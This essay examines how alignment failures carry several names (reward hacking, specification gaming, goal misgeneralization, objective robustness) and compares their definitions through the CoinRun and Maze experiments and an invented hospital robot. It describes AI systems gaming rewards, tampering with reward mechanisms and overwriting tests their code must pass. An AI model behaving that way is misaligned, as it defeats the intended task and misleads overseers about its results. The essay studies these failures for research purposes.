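# When one AI alignment phenomenon has several names: what it costs research, and how split literatures are rejoined

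## What it means for one phenomenon to have several names

AI alignment is the field that tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the aims people intend for them. Much of the work describes how systems fail to do so, and researchers often use two or more names for what looks like the same failure. For example, a paper posted in May 2021 described "objective robustness failures", in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong end. The field now knows it as a paper about "goal misgeneralization". The conference version, Langosco, Koch and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), adopted the new term and mentioned the old one in a footnote. The conference's website also lists a version of the work that still carries the old name, Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement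 Learning*.

When a phenomenon has two names, someone who searches for one can miss papers that use only the other. How much this harms alignment research is an open question, and answering it requires deciding what counts as the same phenomenon and what counts as harm.

### Rewards, proxies and changed situations

The two failures that matter most here come from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes actions that lead to high reward more likely. The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that gets positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

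The owner of a cleaning robot wants a clean house with everything in its place, which is difficult to write down as a rule. Designers therefore tend to use a proxy reward, which is based on something they can measure that usually goes along with the real goal, such as a low amount of visible clutter. A robot trained on this proxy might hide things under tables and in the wrong cabinets and still get an excellent score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as one where optimizing an imperfect proxy reward function leads to poor performance on the true reward function.

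A system can also go wrong when the reward function is right. Training covers a limited range of situations, and people then use the system in others, a change machine-learning researchers call a distribution shift. In the best-known experiment by Langosco's group, an agent learned to play a video game in which the only reward was 10 points for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward alone.

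Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training reward was correct. The standard example is the agent that runs past the coin.

Reward exploitation is behaviour that scores well on a flawed measure but defeats the measure's purpose. The term is a neutral label for what the literature calls reward hacking, specification gaming or reward gaming, among other names.

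The distinction depends on whether the measure itself was at fault. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes in much the same way between "goal misspecification" and "goal misgeneralisation". Its example of misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur in one system, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalizes badly from it.

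### Parallel names, near-synonyms and shared names

Parallel names are two or more terms used at the same time for what is, or is taken to be, one phenomenon. "Objective robustness failure" and "goal misgeneralization" are a clear example, since the same researchers applied both to the same work. Skalse and colleagues use two names in a single paper, "reward gaming" in the title and "reward hacking" in the abstract.

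Near-synonyms are harder to handle because their cases overlap heavily but not completely, so only some findings carry over from one to the other. For example, some researchers use "inner misalignment" for any system that competently pursues the wrong goal after a distribution shift. Others use it only when the trained system itself contains a search process with its own objective. The coin experiment demonstrates inner misalignment in the broad sense, but it does not show that any such search process exists. Small differences can remain even when authors agree on a term. Langosco's group took "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), whose definition extends beyond reinforcement learning.

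One name can also have several meanings. The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings of that term. In the first, training reinforces undesired behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, as when a boat in a racing game learns to circle and collect power-ups instead of racing. In the second, which the post calls task gaming, a model cheats on a task set in words, for instance by overwriting the tests its code is supposed to pass. The two often occur together, but a model can cheat on a task even if no flawed training reward taught it to.

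Researchers do not use "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" consistently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) gives "specification gaming" as another name for reward hacking, but also lists it as one of six categories of reward hacking. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) instead associates reward hacking with training and studies specification gaming in deployment. The boundary between reward hacking and goal misgeneralization also varies. Reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the mechanism that produces its reward, is another of the six categories of reward hacking in the 2025 paper, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says it can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

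Psychologists have had names for the resulting mistakes for about a century. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Edward Thorndike described it in 1904 as an "unthinking acceptance of verbal equality as proof of real equality" (quoted in Lawson and Robins, 2021). The jangle fallacy is assuming that two things are different because they have different names. *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Truman Kelley's 1927 book on educational measurement, which used "intelligence" and "achievement" as its example. *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* gives a more recent example, "grit" and "conscientiousness".

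In alignment, a reader would commit the jangle fallacy by counting the 2021 and 2022 versions of the coin paper as evidence for two separate problems. An example of the jingle fallacy would be seeing a model cheat on a coding test and concluding, from the words "reward hacking" alone, that its training reward must have been flawed. Both fallacies are inferences that readers make. Parallel names make the jangle fallacy easier to commit, but a field can have many of them without anyone being misled, so a list of synonyms is not by itself evidence of harm.

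### Why the names multiply

In *Old Wine in a New Bottle*, Güss and Powell (2026) looked at the many pairs of terms psychologists have used for fast and slow thinking, and offered three possible reasons for them. Scientific language changes as theories change, researchers want to bring out a subtlety the existing term misses, and universities reward people for coining terms, since a successful term stays attached to its author's name. These are suggestions rather than findings, but all three are plausible for alignment too, which also has some conditions of its own.

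One reason a phenomenon gets several names is that ideas in AI alignment appear in very different places. Langosco's group based two of its experiments on designs that Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett had each posted on internet forums. For years, researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed programs by a process modelled on natural selection, passed around unwritten stories of programs that got around their designers' intentions. Joel Lehman and colleagues collected these stories in 2020. Of the 26 further cases in the collection by Dharna and colleagues, 16 are newly documented. An anecdote has no title, abstract or keywords, so the next person to run into the same behaviour has little to search for and may well give it a new name.

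Programs exploit badly written objectives in evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning and language model research, and each community describes this failure in terms of its own methods. *What are we really measuring?* lists separate research traditions and poor communication between subfields among the reasons one phenomenon can have several names in psychology. Langosco and colleagues noted that goal misgeneralization can resemble a problem in supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), where models rely on features that stop being reliable outside the training data. A specialist in that problem would not naturally use the word "goal" for it.

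Researchers also prefer terms that fit their own account of what goes wrong. In a post on specification gaming, DeepMind (2020) used "task specification" broadly, to include the choice of training environment and auxiliary rewards as well as the design of the main reward. For anyone who holds that view, "reward hacking" is too narrow, because it locates the fault in the reward alone. Using "goal misgeneralization" also assumes that it is useful to describe the trained system as having a goal. Choosing between such terms is partly a way of taking a position, so researchers may have to agree on the theory before they can agree on vocabulary.

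### Four possible costs and how to recognize them

In 1995 the psychologist Jack Block wrote that the jingle and jangle fallacies "waste scientific time" (quoted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020). Hanfstingl and colleagues warn of parallel fields that operate independently. These claims are plausible but hard to test as stated, because wasted time can mean at least four things, each needing its own kind of evidence.

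The first is missed prior work, where researchers do not know of an earlier result because it was published under another name. A missing citation is not enough to establish this, because the researchers may have known the other paper and thought it marginal, run out of space, or finished their own before it appeared. Better evidence would be a statement by the researchers that they had overlooked it, or a revised version that adds the reference and corrects the text. Claims of priority are a good place to look. For example, Langosco and colleagues wrote that no previous academic work had focused on goal misgeneralization. Readers can check such a claim by looking for earlier papers on the same behaviour under other names, although finding one would show only that the claim was wrong, not why the researchers made it.

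Repeated experiments are a more serious loss, and claiming that one occurred should require stronger evidence. One would have to show that two studies addressed the same question with essentially the same set-up, that the later team did not know of the earlier study, and that the second study added little. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Repeating an experiment with a different model or environment tests whether the result holds generally, and a team that gets the same result without knowing of the first study provides, in some ways, stronger confirmation than a deliberate replication would. The loss is mainly the other work the later team could have done, which nobody observes.

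Having several names for one phenomenon can weaken citation trails. A reader who follows a paper's references backwards, and later papers' citations of it forwards, should reach the other important work on the subject. The trail breaks if authors who use one name seldom cite authors who use the other. Researchers can count these citations, but a low count means little without a comparison, because authors in different communities cite each other less even when they share a vocabulary, and near-synonyms may differ enough in meaning to justify separate reading. A more informative measure would compare how often papers that use different names for the phenomenon cite each other with how often papers that share a name do, when both groups are equally close in subject, date and community.

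Of the problems that multiple names cause, harder search is the easiest to measure directly. Güss and Powell argue that a reviewer who forgets the sixth or seventh search term could end up with large gaps in knowledge. Testing this in alignment would require a set of papers that experts had read and judged relevant, whatever terms the papers used. One could then compare searches by their recall (the share of all relevant papers that a search finds) and precision (the share of the papers found that are relevant). A large number of results for a second term would not show that the first search had missed relevant papers, because many of the results may concern something else or may have already appeared under the first term.

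These four problems overlap. One unfamiliar word may make a paper hard to find, keep it out of a reference list and lead another laboratory to repeat its work, so adding up the four would count the same paper several times. One problem can also occur without the others, as when a researcher's search fails but a colleague mentions the paper.

### The case for several names

However, different names may reflect real differences. *Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists have worried more about redundant terms than about ambiguous ones, partly because standard statistical tools make redundancy easier to detect, so real conceptual variety can look like needless duplication. According to *A Conceptual Framework to Integrate Research Programs on Self-Regulation in Education*, choosing a single term usually doesn't work either, because each competing term typically has some evidence in its favour.

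New names can also bring in new readers. A machine-learning researcher who has never visited an alignment forum won't know the term "inner misalignment" but will recognize "robustness" and "generalization" as established topics, and may read a paper with either word in its title.

Merging the terms for flawed training rewards and task gaming could lose a useful distinction. Developers can repair the reward or the training environment if a flawed reward taught a model to cheat, but that repair may do nothing if the cheating came from elsewhere, such as a general persistence the model learned from well-designed tasks. A developer who had only the term "reward hacking" would have less reason to look for another repair.

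## Do the names mean the same thing? Comparing the definitions

Using different names splits a literature only if the names refer to the same problem or related ones. If "reward hacking" and "goal misgeneralization" referred to unrelated problems, researchers working on one would lose little by ignoring the other. Several of these terms have published definitions precise enough to compare.

### Reward hacking: two rewards that disagree

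A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Its expected return, J, is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Skalse and colleagues, in a version of their paper titled *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. They call the two functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

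J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected return under one function while lowering it under the other. If no switch within the set does this, the functions are unhackable.

Suppose policy A scores 8 on the proxy reward and 10 on the true reward, while policy B scores 12 and 0. Switching from A to B raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable relative to any set that contains both policies. If B had scored 12 and 10, the switch would not have made them hackable, because the definition requires one reward to rise while the other falls.

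An unhackable pair is uninteresting if the two rewards are "equivalent", meaning that they rank all the policies in the same order, or if at least one of them is "trivial", meaning that it gives every policy the same score. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other unhackable pairs exist over the set of all stationary policies, which are those that depend only on the current state.

The argument is simpler for agents that can also toss a coin at the start to choose a policy, then follow it throughout. Suppose the best policy scores 10 on both rewards, the worst scores 0 on both, and a third scores 4 on the proxy and 6 on the true reward. A fair coin toss between the best and the worst averages 5 on both. Switching from the third policy to the coin toss therefore raises the proxy score from 4 to 5 and lowers the true score from 6 to 5. The same method works whenever a policy falls at different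 points between the worst and the best on the two rewards. The conclusion also holds for stationary policies, though the proof is longer, and even among only those policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

Unhackable pairs are easier to find when the set of policies is finite. If at least two of the policies behave differently, every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both of the other rooms.

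Hackability is a relation between two reward functions, not a description of an agent's behavior, and Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent may never find the policies that make a pair hackable. They also concede that the definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward. An agent is unlikely to find such policies by accident, just as a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. Nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable by this definition, so the label alone is little help in predicting which proxies will cause trouble.

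Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a different definition, which compares the trained system with a "base policy" such as ordinary human driving. The first condition is that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. In their traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do. This condition rules out rewards that nobody would have chosen as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. The second condition is that the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Laidlaw et al. found this pattern in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in a language model trained on human feedback.

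The two definitions can conflict. Suppose the base policy scores 5 on the proxy and 4 on the true reward, training on the proxy produces a policy that scores 12 and 6, and a third available policy scores 8 and 10. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the rewards are hackable, because moving from the third policy to the trained one raises the proxy score and lowers the true score. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, no reward hacking has occurred, because the trained policy's true reward of 6 is still higher than the base policy's 4. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the newer definition and describes it as the less strict of the two. A reader who assumed that "no reward hacking" meant the same thing under both definitions would be committing the jingle fallacy.

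### Goal misgeneralization: competent pursuit of something else

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by how a policy behaves in an environment that differs from its training environment. The policy must get low reward there, and its behaviour must look more like that of an agent pursuing some reward than that of a "device", meaning a fixed policy that need not be good at anything.

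They make the comparison with two probabilities. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of the states a system passed through and the actions it took. The agent mixture is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over possible reward functions R.

For each R, the formula asks how likely the trajectory would be if an agent were pursuing R, and weights the answer by η_agt(R), the plausibility of R before anyone has seen the behaviour. A common choice is to make a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of the reward it earns under R. The device mixture does the same for devices d:

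p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over possible devices d.

p_dev(τ | d) is the chance that d would produce the trajectory. Under Definition 2.1 of the paper, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces in the new environment. One can then work backwards to estimate which reward the system appears to be pursuing.

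Langosco's group checked the definition in a small grid where an agent moves up, down, left or right towards a goal square. Each accessible square had one possible reward, for reaching that square. The group generated four kinds of trajectory and computed both mixtures for each. The results below are negative logarithms, so a lower number means the explanation fits better.

| Behaviour | Agent mixture | Device mixture | Probability of being an agent |
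|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training set-up | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Memorized one route and moves randomly off it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method separated the system that had lost its skills from the three that had kept them. It classified the system that went to the wrong place the same way as the one that always succeeded, so the comparison of mixtures detects competence, and only the low-reward requirement separates misgeneralization from success. This was an easy case because the researchers could list every possible goal. They acknowledge that choosing sensible prior weights over objectives is generally hard and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in large environments. In their video-game experiments, they instead proposed a likely goal,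 such as moving right, and checked whether the behaviour fitted it.

The definition also gives no threshold for "low". The base policy of Laidlaw and colleagues could be one. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers another, the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. For severe failures, it adds a second reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. If the first value is 10 and the second is 0, a system that loses at least 80 per cent of the difference, and so scores 2 or less, is "0.8-catastrophic". By that standard, a robot that knocks over a vase has done harm without causing a catastrophe. Two teams that agree on Definition 2.1 could therefore classify the same robot differently if they chose different thresholds.

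Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* defines the phenomenon in terms of capabilities and behaviour, without using reward functions or mixtures. A model is capable of a task if a small amount of tuning would get it to do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does the task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. The model need not represent a goal internally.

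This covers cases that Definition 2.1 was not written for. Shah's group gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an arithmetic expression, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask about. When the expressions had no unknowns, Gopher still asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Shah's group describes the misgeneralized goal as asking at least one question before answering. Gopher learned the task from its prompt, without reinforcement learning.

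Shah and colleagues' definition is narrower than Definition 2.1 in another respect. Imagine a game-playing agent that cannot see blue objects and runs skilfully past a blue coin to the end of the level. Under Definition 2.1, this would be goal misgeneralization, because the reward is low and the behaviour looks purposeful. Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability, unless a little tuning would teach the agent to see blue. They describe their account of capability as provisional, so the boundary depends partly on how much tuning is allowed.

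### Four neighbouring terms

**Causal confusion** comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) defines it as a failure to identify the true causes of the expert's actions. In one example, a car's dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A system that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. This rule predicts the expert's actions very well but fails on the road. Later papers use the term more broadly. *GABRIL* (2025) applies it to agents that attend to irrelevant, non-causal factors, and calls this a common problem in training neural networks.

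**Shortcut learning** is broader still. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Its simplest example is a network that learned to tell stars from moons by their position in the image. The paper also includes loopholes in reward functions, such as the one a Tetris program exploited by pausing the game to avoid losing, so the term covers both flawed rewards and faulty generalization.

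**Underspecification** describes a training process, not a failure. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a process underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They detect this by repeating the training with different random seeds and checking whether the resulting models behave differently on stress tests. If all the models showed the same defect, they would instead suspect a structural mismatch between the training data and real use.

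Langosco's group says that underspecification is present in two of their environments, but they also report that their agents made the same mistake across several random seeds. A test that varied only the seed might therefore find no underspecification, even though more than one goal fitted the training data. So a case of goal misgeneralization can be correctly described as "underspecified" even if the standard measurement of underspecification would miss it.

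**Mesa-optimization** occurs when a trained model internally runs an optimization algorithm. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, calls such a model a "mesa-optimizer" and the learning algorithm that produces it the "base optimizer". Shah and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a type of goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues disagree, because a mesa-optimizer might have the right objective and a model might misgeneralize without running any optimization. The 2019 definition supports them because it doesn't specify the mesa-optimizer's objective.

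### One robot, eight definitions

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. Engineers train a delivery robot in a hospital and give it a reward of 1 for each package it takes to the ward that ordered it. The package's label names the ward, and in this hospital a lamp above that ward's door is also always lit. They then move the robot to a second hospital, where a lit lamp means that cleaners are at work. The robot steers skilfully around beds and visitors and delivers every package to a ward where cleaners are working.

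| Term | Must the training reward be flawed? | Must the situation change? | Score on the training objective during the failure | Must the system be goal-directed? | Does the robot count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackability (Skalse and colleagues) | Yes, it must disagree with the true reward about some policies | No | High, if hacking occurs | No | No, the reward is correct |
| Reward hacking (Laidlaw and colleagues) | Yes | No, though training may lead the system away from the base policy's usual situations | High | No | No, the reward is correct |
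| Goal misgeneralization (Langosco and colleagues) | No | Yes | Low | Yes, judging by behaviour | Yes |
| Goal misgeneralization (*Goal Misgeneralization*) | No | Yes, though the system may cause the change itself | Low | Yes, judging by behaviour | Yes, if a little tuning would get it to the right ward |
| Causal confusion (de Haan and colleagues) | No, the system learns from demonstrations | Yes | Good match to the demonstrations, poor results in use | No | Not in the original sense, since it did not copy an expert |
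| Shortcut learning (Geirhos and colleagues) | No | Yes, to expose the shortcut | High on familiar data, low on changed data | No | Yes, the lamp is the shortcut |
| Underspecification (D'Amour and colleagues) | No | Only to expose it | Equal on familiar data, varied on stress tests | No | Its training does, if it could equally have produced a robot that reads labels |
| Mesa-optimization (*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*) | No | No | High or low | Yes, internally | Its behaviour cannot settle this |

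The engineers might instead have rewarded the robot for reaching a lit door, because that was easier to detect than a correct delivery. The robot would then behave the same way in the second hospital but get a perfect score on its training reward, so Definition 2.1 would no longer apply. The lamp reward and the true reward would be hackable in the second hospital, although they had agreed completely in the first. Whether Laidlaw and colleagues would call this reward hacking depends on whether lit lamps still correlated with correct deliveries under some base policy in the new building. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen reward can produce failures that look like goal misgeneralization. Choosing between the terms therefore requires knowing what the engineers rewarded, which a video of the robot would not show.

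### A test for synonyms

Two names are synonyms for a given purpose if, among the cases relevant to it, both names apply to the same ones, researchers measure both problems in the same way, and both problems need the same remedy. If the cases differ, knowing how often one problem occurs tells researchers little about how often the other does. If the measurements differ, researchers can't sensibly pool the results. If the remedies differ, a developer who uses one problem's remedy on the other may waste effort or make things worse.

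"Causal confusion" and "causal misidentification" are interchangeable names for the problem de Haan and colleagues described in 2019. Their paper has the first in its title and defines the second in its text, and it uses both for the same failures. They measure the problem by comparing a system that gets extra information, such as the expert's previous action, with one that doesn't. The system with more information can match the expert's recorded choices just as well and still perform worse when it acts for itself. Their remedy is to intervene, either by asking the expert what to do in selected situations or by trying out policies that rely on different possible causes.

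"Copycat problem" is a narrower term than "causal confusion". *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses it for cases of causal confusion in which the misleading cue is the system's previous action. Because researchers know in advance which cue is misleading in these cases, they can use a simpler remedy that doesn't require the system to act in its environment during training. The narrower name is useful because readers can tell from it that this remedy is available.

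Goal misgeneralization and reward hacking meet none of the three criteria. Langosco and colleagues note that a system exploiting a misspecified reward scores highly on that reward, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on its training reward, so their central cases differ. Researchers detect reward hacking by comparing the proxy with some measure of the true reward. To detect goal misgeneralization, they have to test the system in a changed environment and show that it is still competent there.

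Confusing the two could do the most damage when researchers choose a remedy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies training in which situations that separate the true goal from a proxy goal are rare. It proves that ordinary training can then settle on a policy that pursues the proxy goal, because that policy loses too little reward to be ruled out. Its solution is to let an adversary choose the training situations in which the system falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory this prevents the problem. In the paper's experiments it made misgeneralization less common, although some agents still misgeneralized. However, the paper assumes that the reward is reliable in the situations the adversary picks.

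That assumption holds for the first version of the hospital robot. Training it in buildings where the lamps and the labels disagree would teach it to read the labels. If the engineers had rewarded it for reaching lit doors, the same training would make it better at finding lamps. For reward hacking, Laidlaw and colleagues instead recommend penalizing the system for straying too far from the situations the base policy visits. This would not reliably help the first robot. If the base policy is a porter in the first hospital, a robot that follows the lamps and one that reads the labels both end up where the porter would.

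Some failures do not fit neatly under either term. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) studies systems that learn their reward function from human comparisons. If two features always occur together in the comparisons, the learned reward may depend on the wrong one. The paper calls this reward confusion and describes it as causal confusion that occurs during reward learning. The reward model has generalized badly from its data, but an agent that then learns from this model is trained on a flawed reward. Which term fits depends on whether one is describing the reward model or the agent.

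Goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning are near-synonyms, and whether to treat them as the same depends especially on the purpose. Shah and colleagues say that misleading correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, and they cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow. More varied training data is a standard suggestion for both problems, so the shortcut literature is directly relevant to someone deciding how to vary the data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues draw a distinction, however, because work on goal misgeneralization emphasizes shortcuts in the reward function a system appears to pursue, and not just in its policy. This distinction matters for estimating how much harm a failure could do. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use all its skills to make things worse, so the error rate of a classifier that mislabels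 some photographs because of snow is a poor guide to how dangerous such an agent could be.

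## Case history: goal misgeneralization

Alignment researchers discussed goal misgeneralization for about six years before anyone called it that. Enough of the record survives to check which of the four possible problems occurred: missed prior work, repeated experiments, broken citation trails, and harder literature searches.

### The names in order

This account follows the order of the history in Langosco and colleagues' paper. From 2016, people writing about alignment online used "optimization daemon" and "inner optimizer" for a process that arises inside a system while it is being optimized and that optimizes for an objective of its own. A common comparison is with evolution, which selected for genetic fitness and produced humans, who tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. In a 2017 post about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research,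 Jessica Taylor discussed a related worry in terms of "subsystem reasoning", a phrase that places the problem in one part of a system.

Two more sets of terms came out of DeepMind in 2018. Jan Leike and colleagues wrote of a "reward-result gap", the difference between the reward an agent trains on and the reward its behaviour appears to maximize. Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and DeepMind's safety team distinguished the "design objective", which designers use to build a system, from the "revealed objective", which best describes what the system then does. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* equates a mismatch between the design and revealed objectives with both inner misalignment and goal misgeneralization.

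"Mesa-optimization" and "inner alignment" date from a 2019 paper on learned optimization by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. Inner alignment is the problem of getting a learned optimizer to have the same objective as the training process that produced it. Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, published a post the same year on "2-D robustness", which treats whether a system keeps its skills in a new situation and whether it keeps the right objective as separate dimensions. In 2020 Hubinger wrote a post to clarify the terminology, and "objective robustness" became the term for keeping the right objective. The term "goal misgeneralization" followed in 2022.

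The groups that used these names overlapped. Maini worked on both of the 2018 documents and Mikulik on both of the 2019 ones. David Krueger helped write the paper that used "reward-result gap" and later the one that used "goal misgeneralization". Langosco's group thanked Hubinger and Rohin Shah for guidance throughout the project. These researchers therefore did not introduce new names out of ignorance of each other's work.

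Taylor, Mikulik and Hubinger made their contributions on terminology in online posts. An outside machine-learning researcher searching conference proceedings would not have found these posts, even if everyone had agreed on one term in 2016.

### One paper under two titles

The coin paper by Langosco and colleagues first appeared in May 2021 with "objective robustness" in its title. By the 2022 conference, they had replaced that term with "goal misgeneralization". They thank Shah in the acknowledgements for proposing the new term and list his own paper as "forthcoming". Shah's group posted it in October 2022.

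Retitling a paper is about as much as authors can do to get rid of a parallel name, because they cannot change the copies, announcements and summaries that other people have already made. The main records now look like this:

| Record | Name for the failure | Authors as listed |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party copy of the May 2021 preprint | Objective robustness failure | "Jack Koch, et al." |
| Forum post, June 2021 | Objective robustness failure | jbkjr and Lauro Langosco |
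| Website of the 2021 conference | Objective robustness failure | Lauro Langosco di Langosco and Lee Sharkey |
| Conference paper, 2022 | Goal misgeneralization | Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and three others |
| Revised version, January 2023 | Goal misgeneralization | The same five and Laurent Orseau |

The authors' names vary as much as the title. The third-party copy of Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's paper lists Koch first, while the reference list in Shah's paper has "Di Langosco". Someone who knew the work as "Koch et al., 2021" would have to recognize it under a new title, first author and year when it was cited as "Langosco et al., 2022".

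Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey claim, in the abstract on their conference page, to give the first explicit empirical demonstrations of objective robustness failures. Langosco and colleagues claim, in the abstract of their conference paper, to give the first empirical demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The two abstracts define the failure in nearly the same sentence, with "objective" in one and "goal" in the other. A reader who met them separately could reasonably make the mistake of thinking that two research groups had made separate discoveries.

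Langosco and colleagues limited the damage by replacing the text of their existing preprint instead of posting a new one, so old links still lead to the current paper. For instance, a mailing-list notice for Oregon State University's *Alignment Reading Group* gives the old title but also the link. The revised paper also lists "Inner Alignment" and "Objective Robustness" among its keywords, so a full-text search for either older name would find it. Its appendix still labels one type of behaviour an "OR failure", short for objective robustness, apparently left over from the first version.

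Online discussion also provided some cross-references. The forum post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), by jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco, is tagged "Inner Alignment", so readers browsing that tag can find it. A newsletter summary from the same year uses the old title but points readers to earlier items on objective robustness, inner alignment and mesa-optimization, as if they were one topic.

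The retitling therefore split the paper's record, which can make its citations harder to trace. A database that matches papers by preprint number should treat all the versions as one work, but a database that relies on titles and first authors could divide the citations between two entries. This does not show how often the split has misled anyone. Finding out would require comparing the citation counts for each title and checking how many citing papers a reader would miss by following only one.

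### What the agents did

Koch, Langosco and their collaborators adapted their games from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates the levels. The agents saw only the pixels on the screen. By default, each agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, so it could not do well just by memorizing a few routes.

In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin in the test, and doing it in more levels helped further.

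An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the group estimated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end missed it less often than this, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

The group also examined two parts of the trained network separately. The "actor" chooses the moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward is still to come. They had learned different proxies for the coin, with the actor learning to move right and the critic learning to value the end of the level.

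Shah's group repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm and got the same main result. When they trained an agent with coins spread over the last fifth of the level, it learned to find coins anywhere. They differed from Langosco's group on one detail. Making the coin invisible barely changed the original agent's reward, which suggested to them that the agent had only been touching coins by accident.

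In one of the two versions of Maze, a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese that is always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers later put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random points within a small region around the corner, so that the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. To their surprise, the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

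In the other version, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of a sample of 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The training reward fits both a goal of reaching lines and a goal of reaching yellow things, so this was goal misgeneralization if the designers wanted lines, but not if they wanted yellow things.

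The objects in this experiment changed along with the paper's title. In the 2021 forum post, the agent trained on a yellow gem and then chose between a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always took the star. The conference paper reaches the same conclusion about colour and shape, but anyone describing the experiment from an old record will name objects that do not appear in that paper.

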